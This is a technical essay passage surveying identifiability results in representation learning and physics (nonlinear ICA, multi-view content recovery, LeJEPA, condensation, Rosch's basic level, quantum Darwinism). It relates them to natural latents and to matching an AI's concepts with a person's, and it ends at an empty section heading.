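If the mixing is linear, independent latents can be recovered up to order and scale when they are not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of t1 forces t2 to be near 0, so t1 and t2 are not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore looks for linear combinations of the data that are independent of one another. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the identifiability proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. Biased coins work similarly. If A lands heads 60% of the time and B 70%,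 A xor B is not independent of either flip, so A and B are the only two independent bits that together describe the pair.

This remedy fails if the mixing function can be nonlinear. If we transform each of two independent uniform variables into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the transformation, we again get two independent uniform variables, but each now depends on both originals. Fitting the data therefore can't recover the individual latents without further information.

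### Auxiliary variables and interventions

One such source is a second variable that affects the latents, such as the time of day. Suppose s1 and s2 both have variance 1 in the morning, but the variance of s2 rises to 4 in the evening. In the morning, t1 and t2 are independent, so the rotated model satisfies independence equally well. In the evening their correlation is 0.6, so a researcher who requires independence at both times can reject the rotation.

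Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a general framework. The auxiliary variable u can be a time index, the history of a time series or other available information. The latents must be independent of one another given u:

log p(s|u) = q1(s1,u) + q2(s2,u) + …

The mixing function must be invertible, and u must change the latents' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. The theorem then guarantees that each latent can be recovered separately, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. To find the latents, one trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of x and u from pairs in which u comes from elsewhere in the data. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) also describes this procedure. These early theorems assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis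 of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that they don't specify how much data is enough in practice.

When latents cause one another, and so are not independent, researchers can use interventions, which change how some latents arise but leave the mixing function unchanged. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that when the mixing function is a matrix, a logarithmic number of interventions is enough for identifiability, even if nobody knows which latents each one affected. The paper's method recovers the latents, their causal graph and the targets of the interventions, with finite-sample guarantees.

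In the terms of natural latents, the data x and the time of day u are two observables, and the hidden variables s mediate between them because u affects x only through s. But s is not a redund, because x determines it and u doesn't. An AI that used the time of day as its latent would also satisfy mediation, but it would lack s. Nonlinear ICA can reach its stronger conclusion because its theorem covers only models of the assumed form, which excludes such an AI.

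### Content that two views share

The closest relative of redundancy comes from work on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. A common method makes two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trains an encoder to give both versions the same output. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the latents into content C, which stays the same in both versions, and style S, which may change:

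X1 = f(C,S1) and X2 = f(C,S2)

They assume that f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, that the latents' density is positive almost everywhere, and that each style variable has some chance of changing. The latents may depend on one another. The encoder e minimises

E‖e(X1) − e(X2)‖² − H(e(X1))

where H is entropy adapted to continuous variables and the output has as many dimensions as the content. By their theorem, the output is then an invertible function of the content. An output that depended on style would differ between the views, and one that left out some content would have less entropy than it could. They call this block-identifiability, because it fixes the content as a whole and not its individual variables.

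The first term of the objective enforces redundancy, since it is zero only if the two images give the same output. The second term selects the largest redund. This is the Gács–Körner problem for continuous variables, and the reasoning resembles marking rows and columns in the grid of notes. If the possible styles form one connected region, a series of small style changes can turn any image into any other with the same content, so a shared output must be the same for all of them.

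Mediation is a separate matter. Because f is invertible, once the content is known each image carries exactly the information in its style. Therefore

I(X1;X2|C) = I(S1;S2|C)

and the content is a natural latent if and only if the two styles are independent given the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues don't require this, since they let some style variables stay the same from one view to the next.

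Maya's and Tom's notes are a discrete version, in which the shared flips (A,B) are the content and the private flips are the style. If Tom copies Maya's private flip a quarter of the time and otherwise flips his own coin, their private results match 62.5% of the time. (A,B) is still the largest redund, but its mediation error rises from 0 to 0.046 bits. If the style were a continuous variable with a one-in-four chance of staying exactly the same, the error would be infinite.

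When the styles are independent given the content, the two theories agree, because the encoder's output, the content and any natural latent over the two images all determine one another. When the styles are dependent, the content is still a redund, so by Theorem 1 the latents of any AI must contain it if they mediate, along with some information about the style. Theorem 1 covers more kinds of AI here, because von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem for generative models requires the second model to have the same content-and-style form as the first. Their work also provides a training objective that finds the shared variable, which Theorem 1 does not.

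They tested the objective on simulated data with five content and five style variables. In every setting, the encoder's output explained at least 98% of the variance in the content. It explained only 7% of the variance in the style when all the latents were independent, but 80% when the style depended on the content, in which case the content itself carries information about the style.

In tests on rendered images of seven kinds of object, the results depended heavily on the choice of alterations. With small crops alone, the background colour could be recovered almost perfectly from the output, but the score for the kind of object was 0.14, about what random guessing among seven would give. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the score for the kind of object rose to 1.00 and the output contained almost no information about the background colour.

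*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any number of views, each of which may depend on only some latents. In its medical example, an X-ray shows a broken bone, an MRI scan shows the surrounding tissue and a blood sample shows an infection. Each view has its own smooth, invertible mixing function. The theorem shows that, for any chosen set of views, the block of latents they all share can be recovered up to a smooth invertible transformation.

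Which latents count as content therefore depends on the chosen views, just as a redund depends on the chosen observables. In one of the paper's examples, with six latents and four views, the first two views share four latents, but all four views share only two. Comparing the latents shared by different sets of views can isolate smaller blocks. If views 1 and 2 share latents 1, 2, 3 and 5, while views 1 and 3 share latents 1, 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is latents 1, 2 and 3.

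### Recovery up to a rotation

In the theorems about content, part of the scene stays exactly the same. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a world in which everything drifts. LeJEPA is a self-supervised method that gives related images similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. The world has N independent standard Gaussian latents, and between two views each one changes by

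z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. If the representation is exactly Gaussian and the views are as close as that allows, the representation is a rotation or reflection of the true latents.

The proof divides each output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w1, w2, w3 and so on of its variance. The correlation between the two views' outputs is then

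w1ρ + w2ρ² + w3ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

If ρ is 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while an output that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of only 0.855. Aligning the views therefore removes every nonlinear distortion. Rotations remain because they change neither the correlation nor the Gaussian distribution.

Their second theorem shows that among worlds with independent latents, a constant distribution over time and additive noise, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. This is the reverse of linear ICA, where Gaussian latents are the ones that can't be separated. They say that for other distributions in this class, recovery still holds up to a monotonic transformation, which would count as relabelling for natural latents.

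The result also tolerates error. Suppose the training loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the representation's covariance matrix is within ε of the ideal one. Some rotation of the true latents is then within a mean squared error of

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

With two latents, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0, a loss 4.5% above the minimum allows an error of up to 5.5% of the latents' variance.

In simulations with up to 2,048 latents, a linear readout of the representation explained over 99.9% of the latents' variance. On images of a two-joint robot arm, the readout explained up to 95% of the variance when Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from a Gaussian. When the angles came from goal-directed arm movements, it explained at most 80% for one joint and 87% for the other, and it failed almost completely for one joint when the two views were only one or two frames apart. Those movements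 violated several assumptions at once, so the drop can't be attributed to their non-Gaussian distribution alone.

The recovered latents are not natural latents between the two images. The first image determines z, but the second is only correlated with it, so z, like Maya's whole note, is a mediator but not a redund. A model could use z′ instead and leave z uncertain. LeJEPA's encoder recovers a rule for reading the state from any single image. This recovery depends on the assumed world and the training objective.

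Later work tries to loosen these limits. In one experiment with four non-Gaussian latents, *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) raised linear recovery from 0.68 to 0.83 by replacing the Gaussian target with one that matched the latents' geometry. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove the remaining rotation and recover individual latents up to order and sign. *SplitJEPA* (2026) aims to separate the latents that change from those that don't.

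### Models that make nearly the same predictions

Some theorems compare two trained models directly, as Wentworth and Lorell do. Many classifiers and language models map each input x to a vector f(x) and each possible output y to a vector g(y), and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models give identical probabilities, and their vectors have the same dimension and vary in every direction, then one model's f(x) is an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

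Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are only almost identical. They built two models that have the same most likely output for each input but arrange the output vectors in different orders. As those vectors get longer, the probability of that output approaches 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between the models approaches zero. The input vectors do not change, and no linear transformation relates one model's input vectors to the other's.

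In that construction, a nonlinear transformation does relate them. The information is recoverable in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, but an engineer who translates with a linear readout would miss it. The million-bit channel example was worse in that respect because one agent's latent lacked the other's information altogether, though the KL divergence there was about 50 bits.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restores the guarantee by measuring closeness between the models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before conversion to probabilities. It proves that a small average difference in logits implies nearly linear similarity. KL divergence bounds this distance only if every probability is at least some τ, and then only up to a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so τ can't exceed 1/50,000 and the factor is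 at least 23 million. In the paper's experiments, a student network trained to match a teacher's logits kept more of the teacher's linearly readable concepts than one trained on KL divergence.

### How the assumptions compare

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two claims that earlier work often merged. Statistical identifiability means that training the same kind of model again gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches a latent variable that generated the data. Their theorem shows that a network's inner layers are statistically identifiable, up to a rotation and a small error, if the data determine the network's final outputs and the later layers nearly preserve distances. Linear ICA can then remove most of the rotation.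 Only their structural result requires an assumption about how the world generates data.

Natural latents are closer to the statistical kind, because Wentworth and Lorell never assume that either agent's latent is the true one. But the two agents' models don't have to share an architecture, a training method or even a type of latent.

| Result | Restriction on mixing or model | Observables | True latent assumed | Approximate version | Unique up to |
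|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICA | Invertible mixing; latents independent given u | Data and an auxiliary variable | Yes | Not in the early theorems | Order and a transformation of each latent |
| Shared content | Smooth, invertible mixing | Two or more views | Yes | No, exact sharing | Invertible function of the whole block |
| LeJEPA | Mixing that an encoder can undo; independent Gaussian latents | Pairs of views | Yes | Yes, in squared error | Rotation or reflection |
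| Equal predictions | Fixed form of output layer | Inputs and outputs | No | Yes for logits, not for KL divergence alone | Invertible linear transformation |
| Natural latents | Any model whose latents mediate | Two or more | No | Yes, in bits, if predictions agree | Any one-to-one relabelling |

The entries in the last column differ in strength. A rotation keeps distances and angles, so an engineer who has recovered latents up to a rotation can read each one with a linear formula. One-to-one relabelling allows any scrambling that loses no information. Theorems that permit fewer transformations make translation easier, but they need assumptions that are hard to check. Klindt and colleagues concede, for example, that one can't tell from observations alone whether the world's latents are Gaussian.

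### Which variable a person has in mind

None of these theorems includes a person. Nonlinear ICA looks for latents that are independent given u, but people routinely use concepts that don't meet this condition. Height and weight are correlated among adults of the same age and sex, so a method that requires independence can't return them as two of its components, even though doctors find both useful. In the theorems about content, whoever chooses the alterations decides what counts as content. In the experiment with seven kinds of object, "background colour" and "kind of object" each became content under some choice of crops and colour changes.

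An AI may also not need a person's variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the cost function doesn't change under rotation, planning with rotated latents gives the same plan at the same cost. An arm could therefore reach its target just as well with axes that mix its two joint angles. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice of axes by identifying distances and angles between latent states. These can establish how similar two states are, but not which direction a person calls "elbow".

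Natural latents leave a similar gap. A natural latent over the patches of the bicycle photograph would combine the paint's colour with the lighting and the focus, but a buyer who asks for a red bicycle means only the paint. Learning that requires studying how the buyer uses the word "red".

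## Choosing among nested latents at different levels of detail

A person who points at a pet named Rex and says "dog" could mean Rex, dogs in general or mammals. All three can be natural latents, because the natural latent depends on the chunking, which is how we divide a system into observables.

Suppose each cell of an animal contains a 10-bit genome, in which 2 bits are the same in all mammals, 3 are the same throughout a species, and 5 are specific to the individual. Before sequencing any of them, a biologist treats these bits as independent fair coin flips, then compares two cells.

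| Observables | Natural latent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two of Rex's cells | Mammal traits, dog traits and Rex's own traits | 10 |
| A cell from Rex and one from Bella, another dog | Mammal traits and dog traits | 5 |
| A cell from Rex and one from a horse | Mammal traits | 2 |

Each latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, so it is unique up to isomorphism for its own pair of cells. Because Wentworth and Lorell require both agents to use the same observables, their theorems apply to one row at a time. An AI whose latents mediate between the cells in all three rows must contain all three latents. An engineer looking for "dog" in that AI has three candidates and can't use the natural latent conditions to choose among them.

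Real dogs are less regular than these genomes. One may have three legs, so you can't learn from a single dog that dogs usually have four. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use large random sets of dogs as the observables, with perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 animals in each. Collecting these sets requires already knowing which animals are dogs. They acknowledge this apparent circularity and answer it with clustering, which works out the groups and their typical properties together.

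### Chunks of space and time

Wentworth says the causal structure of the world supplies an initial set of observables, each a small chunk of space and time. An agent can't entirely avoid this chunking, because its sensors and limbs are in particular places at particular times. He grants that the agent can still use larger or smaller chunks and vary their size from place to place, but he expects locality to settle most of what matters.

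The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet in which tiny magnets sit on a grid and each tends to line up with its neighbours. Individual magnets make poor observables because neighbours affect each other directly. But when the coupling is strong, large patches that are far apart are nearly independent given the direction in which most magnets point, and any one patch reveals that direction. Wentworth and Lorell note that many ways of choosing the patches lead to approximately the same latent, so a person and an AI don't have to choose the same patches.

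The chunks have to be a suitable size. A reader of the same post pointed out that no single atom shows whether it belongs to a dog, and Wentworth and Lorell agreed that strong redundancy over atoms is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. But weak redundancy allows for the loss of only one atom, and a dog would still be recognisable after losing far more. They would like a condition under which, for example, most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. The obvious version fails because one can construct variables that reveal a message to someone who has 2% of them and nothing to someone who has fewer. Each of these variables needs an enormous amount of entropy, so limiting the size of the variables might make the condition work.

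Locality also doesn't explain why anyone would group Rex with Bella. Dogs are scattered across the world, and many live closer to a cat than to another dog. Someone can build the concept of "dogs in general" from small regions of space, but they still have to decide to compare the regions that contain dogs.

Using more animals at once doesn't separate the two levels that the engineer wants to tell apart. Suppose the observables are one cell each from Rex, Bella and a horse. A mediator must include the dog traits, because Rex and Bella share them, but those traits can't be recovered from the horse's cell, so no latent is natural in the strong sense. Both the mammal traits and the dog traits can be recovered from any two of the three cells, so those 5 bits form a natural latent in the weak sense, but this latent combines the two levels.

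### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, separates the levels of detail by allowing a different latent for every nonempty subset of the observables. *Elementary condensation*, an introduction to the theory, calls the subset that a latent is about its "scope". Three observables have seven possible scopes, and a latent with nothing to represent can be constant. The only rule is that the latents whose scopes include an observable must together determine it. The best arrangement for the three animals is as follows.

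| Scope | Latent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rex, Bella and the horse | Mammal traits | 2 |
| Rex and Bella | Dog traits | 3 |
| Rex | Rex's own traits | 5 |
| Bella | Bella's own traits | 5 |
| The horse | Horse traits and this horse's own traits | 8 |

To score an arrangement, imagine that somebody asks about a subset B of the observables. The answer requires reading every latent whose scope overlaps B, and the score is the number of bits read:

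score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | Y_>A), over every scope A that overlaps B

Here Y_A is the latent with scope A, and Y_>A is all the latents whose scopes contain A and at least one other observable. The formula conditions on those latents because anyone who reads Y_A to answer this question also has to read them.

Answering a question about Rex and Bella requires 2 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 15 bits, which is exactly the entropy of their two genomes. If the dog traits were placed too low, with a separate copy in each dog's latent, the same question would require 18 bits. If they were placed too high, at the widest scope, the question about Rex and Bella would still require 15 bits, but a question about the horse would require 13 bits instead of 10.

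The score is at least the entropy of the observables in the question, because the latents determine those observables. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if the score equals this entropy for every possible question. The score is higher when some uncertainty about the latents remains after one has seen the observables, or when the latents depend on one another in ways that those with larger scopes don't explain. A condensation is therefore perfect only if each observable alone determines all the latents whose scopes include it, and the latents depend on one another only through latents with larger scopes.

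Some data don't allow this. In the earlier example, where the three columns contain C, D and C xor D, no column reveals anything about any other single column, so every latent that two or more columns share must be constant. Each column must then store its own bit, and answering a question about all three takes 3 bits, although they hold only 2 bits of information.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any scope, one model's latent at that scope and its latents at all larger scopes containing that scope together determine the corresponding set of latents in the other model, and vice versa.

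The individual latents don't have to match. Suppose a second biologist records the dog traits differently, flipping the first of the three bits whenever the first mammal bit is 1. This is also a perfect condensation, but the second biologist's dog latent alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the first biologist's. Once we include the mammal traits, each biologist's record determines the other's. So the two must agree about what dogs have in common, but not necessarily about what sets dogs apart from other mammals.

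### How condensations relate to natural latents

Results from March 2026 connect the two theories. Suppose a condensation's score is never more than ε above the minimum, and choose any group of its observables. Taken together, the latents whose scopes include at least two members of the group form a weak natural latent over that group, with errors of at most ε. They form a strong natural latent if any two members share almost nothing beyond what the whole group shares. This condition holds for Rex and Bella but not for Rex, Bella and the horse.

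Conversely, any strong natural latent with errors of at most ε gives a condensation within 2ε of perfect. In this condensation, the natural latent has the widest scope, each observable has its own latent, and the other scopes are empty. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem, because no scope lies above the widest one.

Condensation gives a weaker guarantee about any single latent than natural latents do. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, whereas a latent in one perfect condensation is only a function of the other model's whole bundle. But condensation applies to several nested levels at once, even in cases such as the three animals, where no strong natural latent exists.

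### Thirty-six points in four clusters

A published example applies condensation to less tidy data. Each set of data has 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. The clusters within a group lie near each other, and all four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. The positions and the shape vary between sets.

One could model the points in sequence, predicting each from those before it. Answering a question about all 36 points then requires reading an amount of information exactly equal to their entropy, but answering a question about only the last point requires reading the information for every earlier one. An image generator that turns one random vector into all 36 points is even less efficient for questions about a few points, because every question requires reading the whole vector.

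The hierarchical model has a latent for the shape, whose scope is all 36 points, and latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the position of each point within its cluster. Answering a question about two points in the same cluster requires reading the shape, their group centre and their cluster centre once each, then the two individual positions. Points in different groups share only the shape, so answering requires reading both group centres and both cluster centres.

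This model scores much better on most questions but still has some excess, which comes from uncertainty about the latents given only the points in the question. One point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre but little information about the shape. The shape has three possible values, so it can add at most 1.58 bits to the excess.

### When the levels are too close together

Requiring every observable to reveal a latent is too strict for most real data. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat defines an "almost perfect" version, in which any sufficiently large part of a latent's scope must nearly determine the latent, given the latents above it. The number of latents must also be limited, and their dependence on one another must approximately follow the hierarchy.

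How unique this makes the latents depends on how far apart the scopes are. If any two scopes in each model differ by enough observables, Eisenstat expects the latents of the two models to match one to one. If only one model has well-separated scopes, the other model's latents fall into groups that each match one latent in the first. If neither model has well-separated scopes, a small set of latents in each model nearly determines any given latent in the other. He describes these theorems informally, without full statements or proofs.

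His example of a difficult case is a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for the shape of a branch. If the branch is small, the rest of the picture shows the tree's shape well enough to keep the two levels distinct. But if the branch makes up much of the tree, nobody can work out the overall shape without it, so a model may mix information about the two, and the theorem can't guarantee a latent for each. Dogs and mammals are well separated because so many mammals aren't dogs, but a breed and a slightly broader group of similar breeds might not be.

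Counting observables can also be misleading. Many measurements from one corner of an object reveal less about its shape than the same number spread over the whole object. Eisenstat therefore suggests replacing the count with a rule about which sets of observations are informative enough, but notes that this rule would also need justification.

There is some experimental evidence that the score can recover nested levels, but not yet that different models agree on them. *Elementary condensation* reports a test with seven planted yes-or-no facts about sequences of eight tokens. One fact concerned all eight tokens, two concerned four tokens each, and four concerned two tokens each. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that are rarely active, achieved 86% of the possible saving over storing every token separately. It also beat two simpler methods on the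 openings of children's stories.

On random 12-token windows from the web, no method beat storing the tokens separately by more than about 0.1 bits. This may be due to the chunking, because the observables were positions in the window. The third token of one random window reveals little about the third token of another, and *Elementary condensation* suggests that phrases or clauses might work better. The experiments didn't test the agreement theorem, which would require comparing the latents that two separately trained systems find.

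### The level that people name

Even a perfect condensation leaves the engineer with several correct levels of detail to choose from. People tend to prefer one level when they name things, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called the basic level in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976). They asked people to list the attributes of each category in nine families, each with three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair.

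People agreed on 3 attributes for furniture, an average of 9 for categories such as chair, and only about 10 for narrower ones such as kitchen chair. When people named pictures, they nearly always used the basic-level word, such as "chair".

This suggests looking for the level beyond which more detail adds little, though that level depends on what the observer knows. Rosch and her colleagues expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic categories, but their participants treated "tree" and "fish" as basic. An AI that has studied millions of genomes might find so many traits peculiar to each breed that "spaniel" would look basic to it.

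Rosch explained the basic level partly by cue validity, which is how reliably an attribute indicates that something belongs to a category. Cue validity can't select the level by itself, because the broadest category always scores at least as high as the categories nested within it. Every dog is a mammal, for example, so a wagging tail indicates "mammal" at least as reliably as it indicates "dog". Measuring how well a category predicts attributes tends to favor the narrowest category, so a workable rule has to balance the two measures.

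### Colour words and the price of detail

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Compression in Human Color Naming and Its Evolution*, studied such a trade-off in colour words. Their data covered 110 languages from the World Color Survey, whose participants named 330 colour chips, as well as English. They represented what a speaker has in mind, M, as a fuzzy region around a chip in a standard perceptual colour space. The speaker chooses a word W, from which a listener tries to infer the colour U. An efficient language minimises

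I(M;W) − β·I(W;U)

The first term measures how much detail the words carry about what the speaker had in mind, and the second measures how much the listener learns from them about the colour. This is the information bottleneck, and β sets the weight on accuracy relative to detail. The listener can't learn more about the colour from the words than the words carry about what the speaker had in mind, so if β is 1 or less, no language does better than one that uses a single word for everything. As β rises, more categories become worthwhile.

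The languages came within about 0.2 bits of the best possible trade-off on average, and the fitted values of β were only slightly above 1. Small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages. As a check, the researchers shifted each language's categories around the colour wheel, which usually made them less efficient. One weakness is that they had to use the naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour.

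The important result for the engineer is that the languages are at different points along one curve. Many languages have a single word for green and blue, and others have two. Both systems can be efficient, so an AI can't infer which one a speaker uses just from knowing that the speaker's language is efficient. Speakers of the same language can also differ.

### Rules for choosing a level

One possible rule is to choose the level that is most useful for prediction. Suppose a bit of Rex's genome is worth remembering if there is at least a 50% chance that it will describe the next animal one meets. In the information bottleneck, this corresponds to a β of 2.

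| Who is predicting | Next animal is Rex | Another dog | Another mammal | Level kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex's owner | 90% | 8% | 2% | Rex |
| A vet | 1% | 69% | 30% | Dogs |
| A zoologist | 0% | 5% | 95% | Mammals |

The same rule selects a different level for each of them. An AI that works for the owner but learned from the zoologist's records would choose too broad a level. Plentiful memory causes the opposite mistake. If the AI keeps any bit with at least a 0.5% chance of being useful, it will keep Rex's own traits even at the vet's, where "dog" is the more useful concept. Another suggestion is to favour latents that cover more space and time, because they are more likely to matter, but to make exceptions for things nearby. This would normally favour cats in general over one particular cat, but a mouse that lives with that cat should make an exception for it.

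Communication efficiency doesn't reliably identify the intended level of detail either, because speakers often use a word broader than what they mean. In a house with one cat and one dog, Rex, "Don't let the dog out" is short and clear, but it refers only to Rex. An AI that took "the dog" to mean any dog would also keep the neighbour's dog indoors. In "Dogs shouldn't eat chocolate", almost the same word refers to the whole species.

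The remaining option is to ask the person for examples. A learner can pick up a word from a handful of examples only if it already has a short list of candidate meanings. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that without one, learning an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for one-megabyte images would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. Natural latents could supply that list, but nested candidates are especially hard to tell apart because every example of a dog is also an example of a mammal.

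Several examples can still help if the person chose them at random. Suppose one in twenty mammals the person meets is a dog. Three random mammals would all be dogs only once in 8,000 times, so three dogs are strong evidence for "dog" over "mammal". But people rarely choose examples at random. A dog owner asked for three photographs may well send three of their own dog, Rex, and the same reasoning would then favour "Rex" over "dog".

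Examples on either side of a boundary are more useful. If the owner says the word also applies to Bella but not to a horse, only one of the three candidates remains. A detailed model will have more levels to rule out, including one that groups dogs with wolves, and the owner may never have decided whether a wolf counts.

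## Physical objects and persons

A particular chair ought to be easier to recover from a detailed model than a species. Because the chair is rigid, anyone who knows its shape can work out its position and orientation, which engineers call its pose, from the position and angle of one patch of the seat. The pose is therefore redundant across separate patches.

The chair's shape is a separate latent. A patch of the seat doesn't show how tall the back is, so the shape isn't redundant over patches at a single moment. It is redundant over time, because the chair has the same shape on Monday as on Friday. The shape can also be recovered from either of two large samples of the light coming off the chair, such as photographs from different angles, if neither hides much of it.

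Treating the chair as one object makes sense because it has both latents, a pose and a shape. If a leg comes loose, the leg's position no longer reveals the position of the seat. A chair carved from ice loses both latents when it melts.

### What the patches still share

Mediation is harder to satisfy. Suppose the chair's position along a wall has a standard deviation of one metre, and each patch vibrates around its place on the chair with a standard deviation of one millimetre. If all these quantities are jointly normal and the vibrations of two patches have a correlation of 0.5, the patches' positions share almost 10 bits of information. They still share 0.21 bits once the chair's position is known. Adding the common vibration to the latent removes this remaining shared information, as does choosing patches far enough apart to vibrate independently.

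If the patches reveal more than their positions, a natural latent over them must include more than the chair's pose. Thermometers on the patches would all reveal the chair's temperature, and cameras would all reveal the paint and the lighting, so the latent would combine these with the pose. The pose alone is then only a redund, like the colour of the bicycle, and the person still has to specify it.

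One way around this is to treat temperature and lighting as known background. The pose can then be a natural latent given that background, if the person and the AI treat the same things as background.

### Copies of a position in scattered light

People usually find a chair by the light that bounces off it, and Zurek's *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) describes our eyes as intercepting a very small fragment of the scattered photons. In quantum mechanics, the agreement between different fragments needs explaining, because a small object can be in a superposition of two places and measuring it directly generally disturbs it.

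Part of the answer is decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings suppresses superpositions and leaves certain stable states, called pointer states. For a speck of dust, these are definite positions. In Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism, the surroundings also carry away many copies of the information about those states, so many observers can learn the position without touching the object.

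Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated the number of copies for a small sphere that could be in either of two places. They counted how many separate batches of photons would each supply the one bit of information about its location, apart from a missing fraction δ:

R = (t/τ) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)]

Here t is the time the sphere has spent in the light and τ is the time decoherence takes. The formula applies when t is much longer than τ. After 100τ, about 51 batches would each have 90% of the information, and about 23 would each have 99%. The stricter standard reduces the number of copies by only about half, and the number keeps growing as long as the light is on. Riedel and Zurek estimated that one microsecond of sunlight imprints the location of a dust grain one micrometre across about 100 million times.

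Light that arrives equally from all directions leaves no copies, because the photons' directions are already completely random, so they can't store any more information. Riedel and Zurek consider this case very unnatural, since the sun and ordinary lamps light things unevenly.

A more serious problem is that a person might be unable to read the copies. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, points out that the calculation assumes the grain is much smaller than the wavelength of the light and its two possible places are much less than a wavelength apart. The information is then in tiny shifts of the photons' phase, which human eyes can't detect. A grain one micrometre across is about two wavelengths of visible light wide, so the figure of 100 million also relies on the approximation outside its intended range.

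A chair doesn't have this problem. People can see where large objects are through ordinary optics, and the colour and brightness of the light also carry information that people can see. However, Strasberg concludes that redundancy is necessary but not sufficient for objectivity. The natural latent conditions have the same limitation, as the encryption example showed.

### Is the recorded quantity unique?

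Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek prove a uniqueness theorem in *Objective properties from subjective quantum states*. Among all the quantities of an object that leave complete and redundant records in its surroundings, one is the most detailed, and a fragment of the surroundings can reveal no more about any other quantity than the most detailed one does. The proof starts with two quantities that leave such records. Observers can infer them from separate fragments, so the two must be measurable together. Combining them gives a more detailed quantity that also has redundant records, and repeating this step leads to the most detailed one.

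This is the quantum counterpart of the largest redund, but the proof must also show that the two quantities are compatible. As with redunds, the most detailed quantity may be trivial. In a simulation of a particle surrounded by 50 others, only quantities within about 13 degrees of the pointer direction left redundant records.

That theorem assumes that an object has already been chosen. Riedel (2016), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, assumes only that space is divided into small sites, and finds that redundancy is then not enough for uniqueness. For example, two entangled particles can give matching results for either of two incompatible measurements, so each particle holds a record of both quantities. Certain error-correcting codes produce the same ambiguity with any number of records.

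In those codes, every record of one quantity overlaps every record of the other. Riedel proved that the conflict can't arise if each quantity has at least three records in small, well-separated regions. Records of everyday objects easily meet this condition, but he did not show that the result still holds when the records contain small errors.

None of these results requires mediation. In *Quantum Origins Of Objectivity*, Horodecki, Korbicz and Horodecki (2013) add it as a condition they call strong independence, under which fragments of the surroundings are correlated only through their common information about the object. Each fragment then identifies the object's state, and the fragments are independent given that state. For ordinary random variables, this is Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent.

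Horodecki and colleagues call strong independence an idealisation, and real surroundings can violate it. *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (2017) describes states in which every part records the same fact, which makes the fact redundant. In these states, neighbouring parts remain entangled even after one knows the fact, so it is not a mediator.

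*Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism* (Brandão, Piani and Horodecki, 2013) proves that most fragments of an object's surroundings can reveal at most the result of one measurement on the object, and that it is the same measurement for all of them. The proof assumes almost nothing about how the object and its surroundings interact, only that they start out uncorrelated. For a two-state object with 10¹⁵ fragments around it, the theorem holds for 99% of the fragments with an error of about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2. However, the fragments may reveal nothing. If the interaction is chosen at random, any fragment smaller than half the surroundings is almost useless for learning about the object. Redundancy therefore depends on the kinds of interaction that occur in nature.

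Both bodies of work rely on locality to divide the world into parts, but the physicists' theorems concern a single quantum state and what observers can learn from it. They don't imply that an AI must represent the pointer states. Theorem 1 gives a guarantee about the AI's model, provided the model's latents mediate, but it assumes redundancy. Quantum Darwinism helps explain why a chair's position has so many records.

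### The evidence for who someone is

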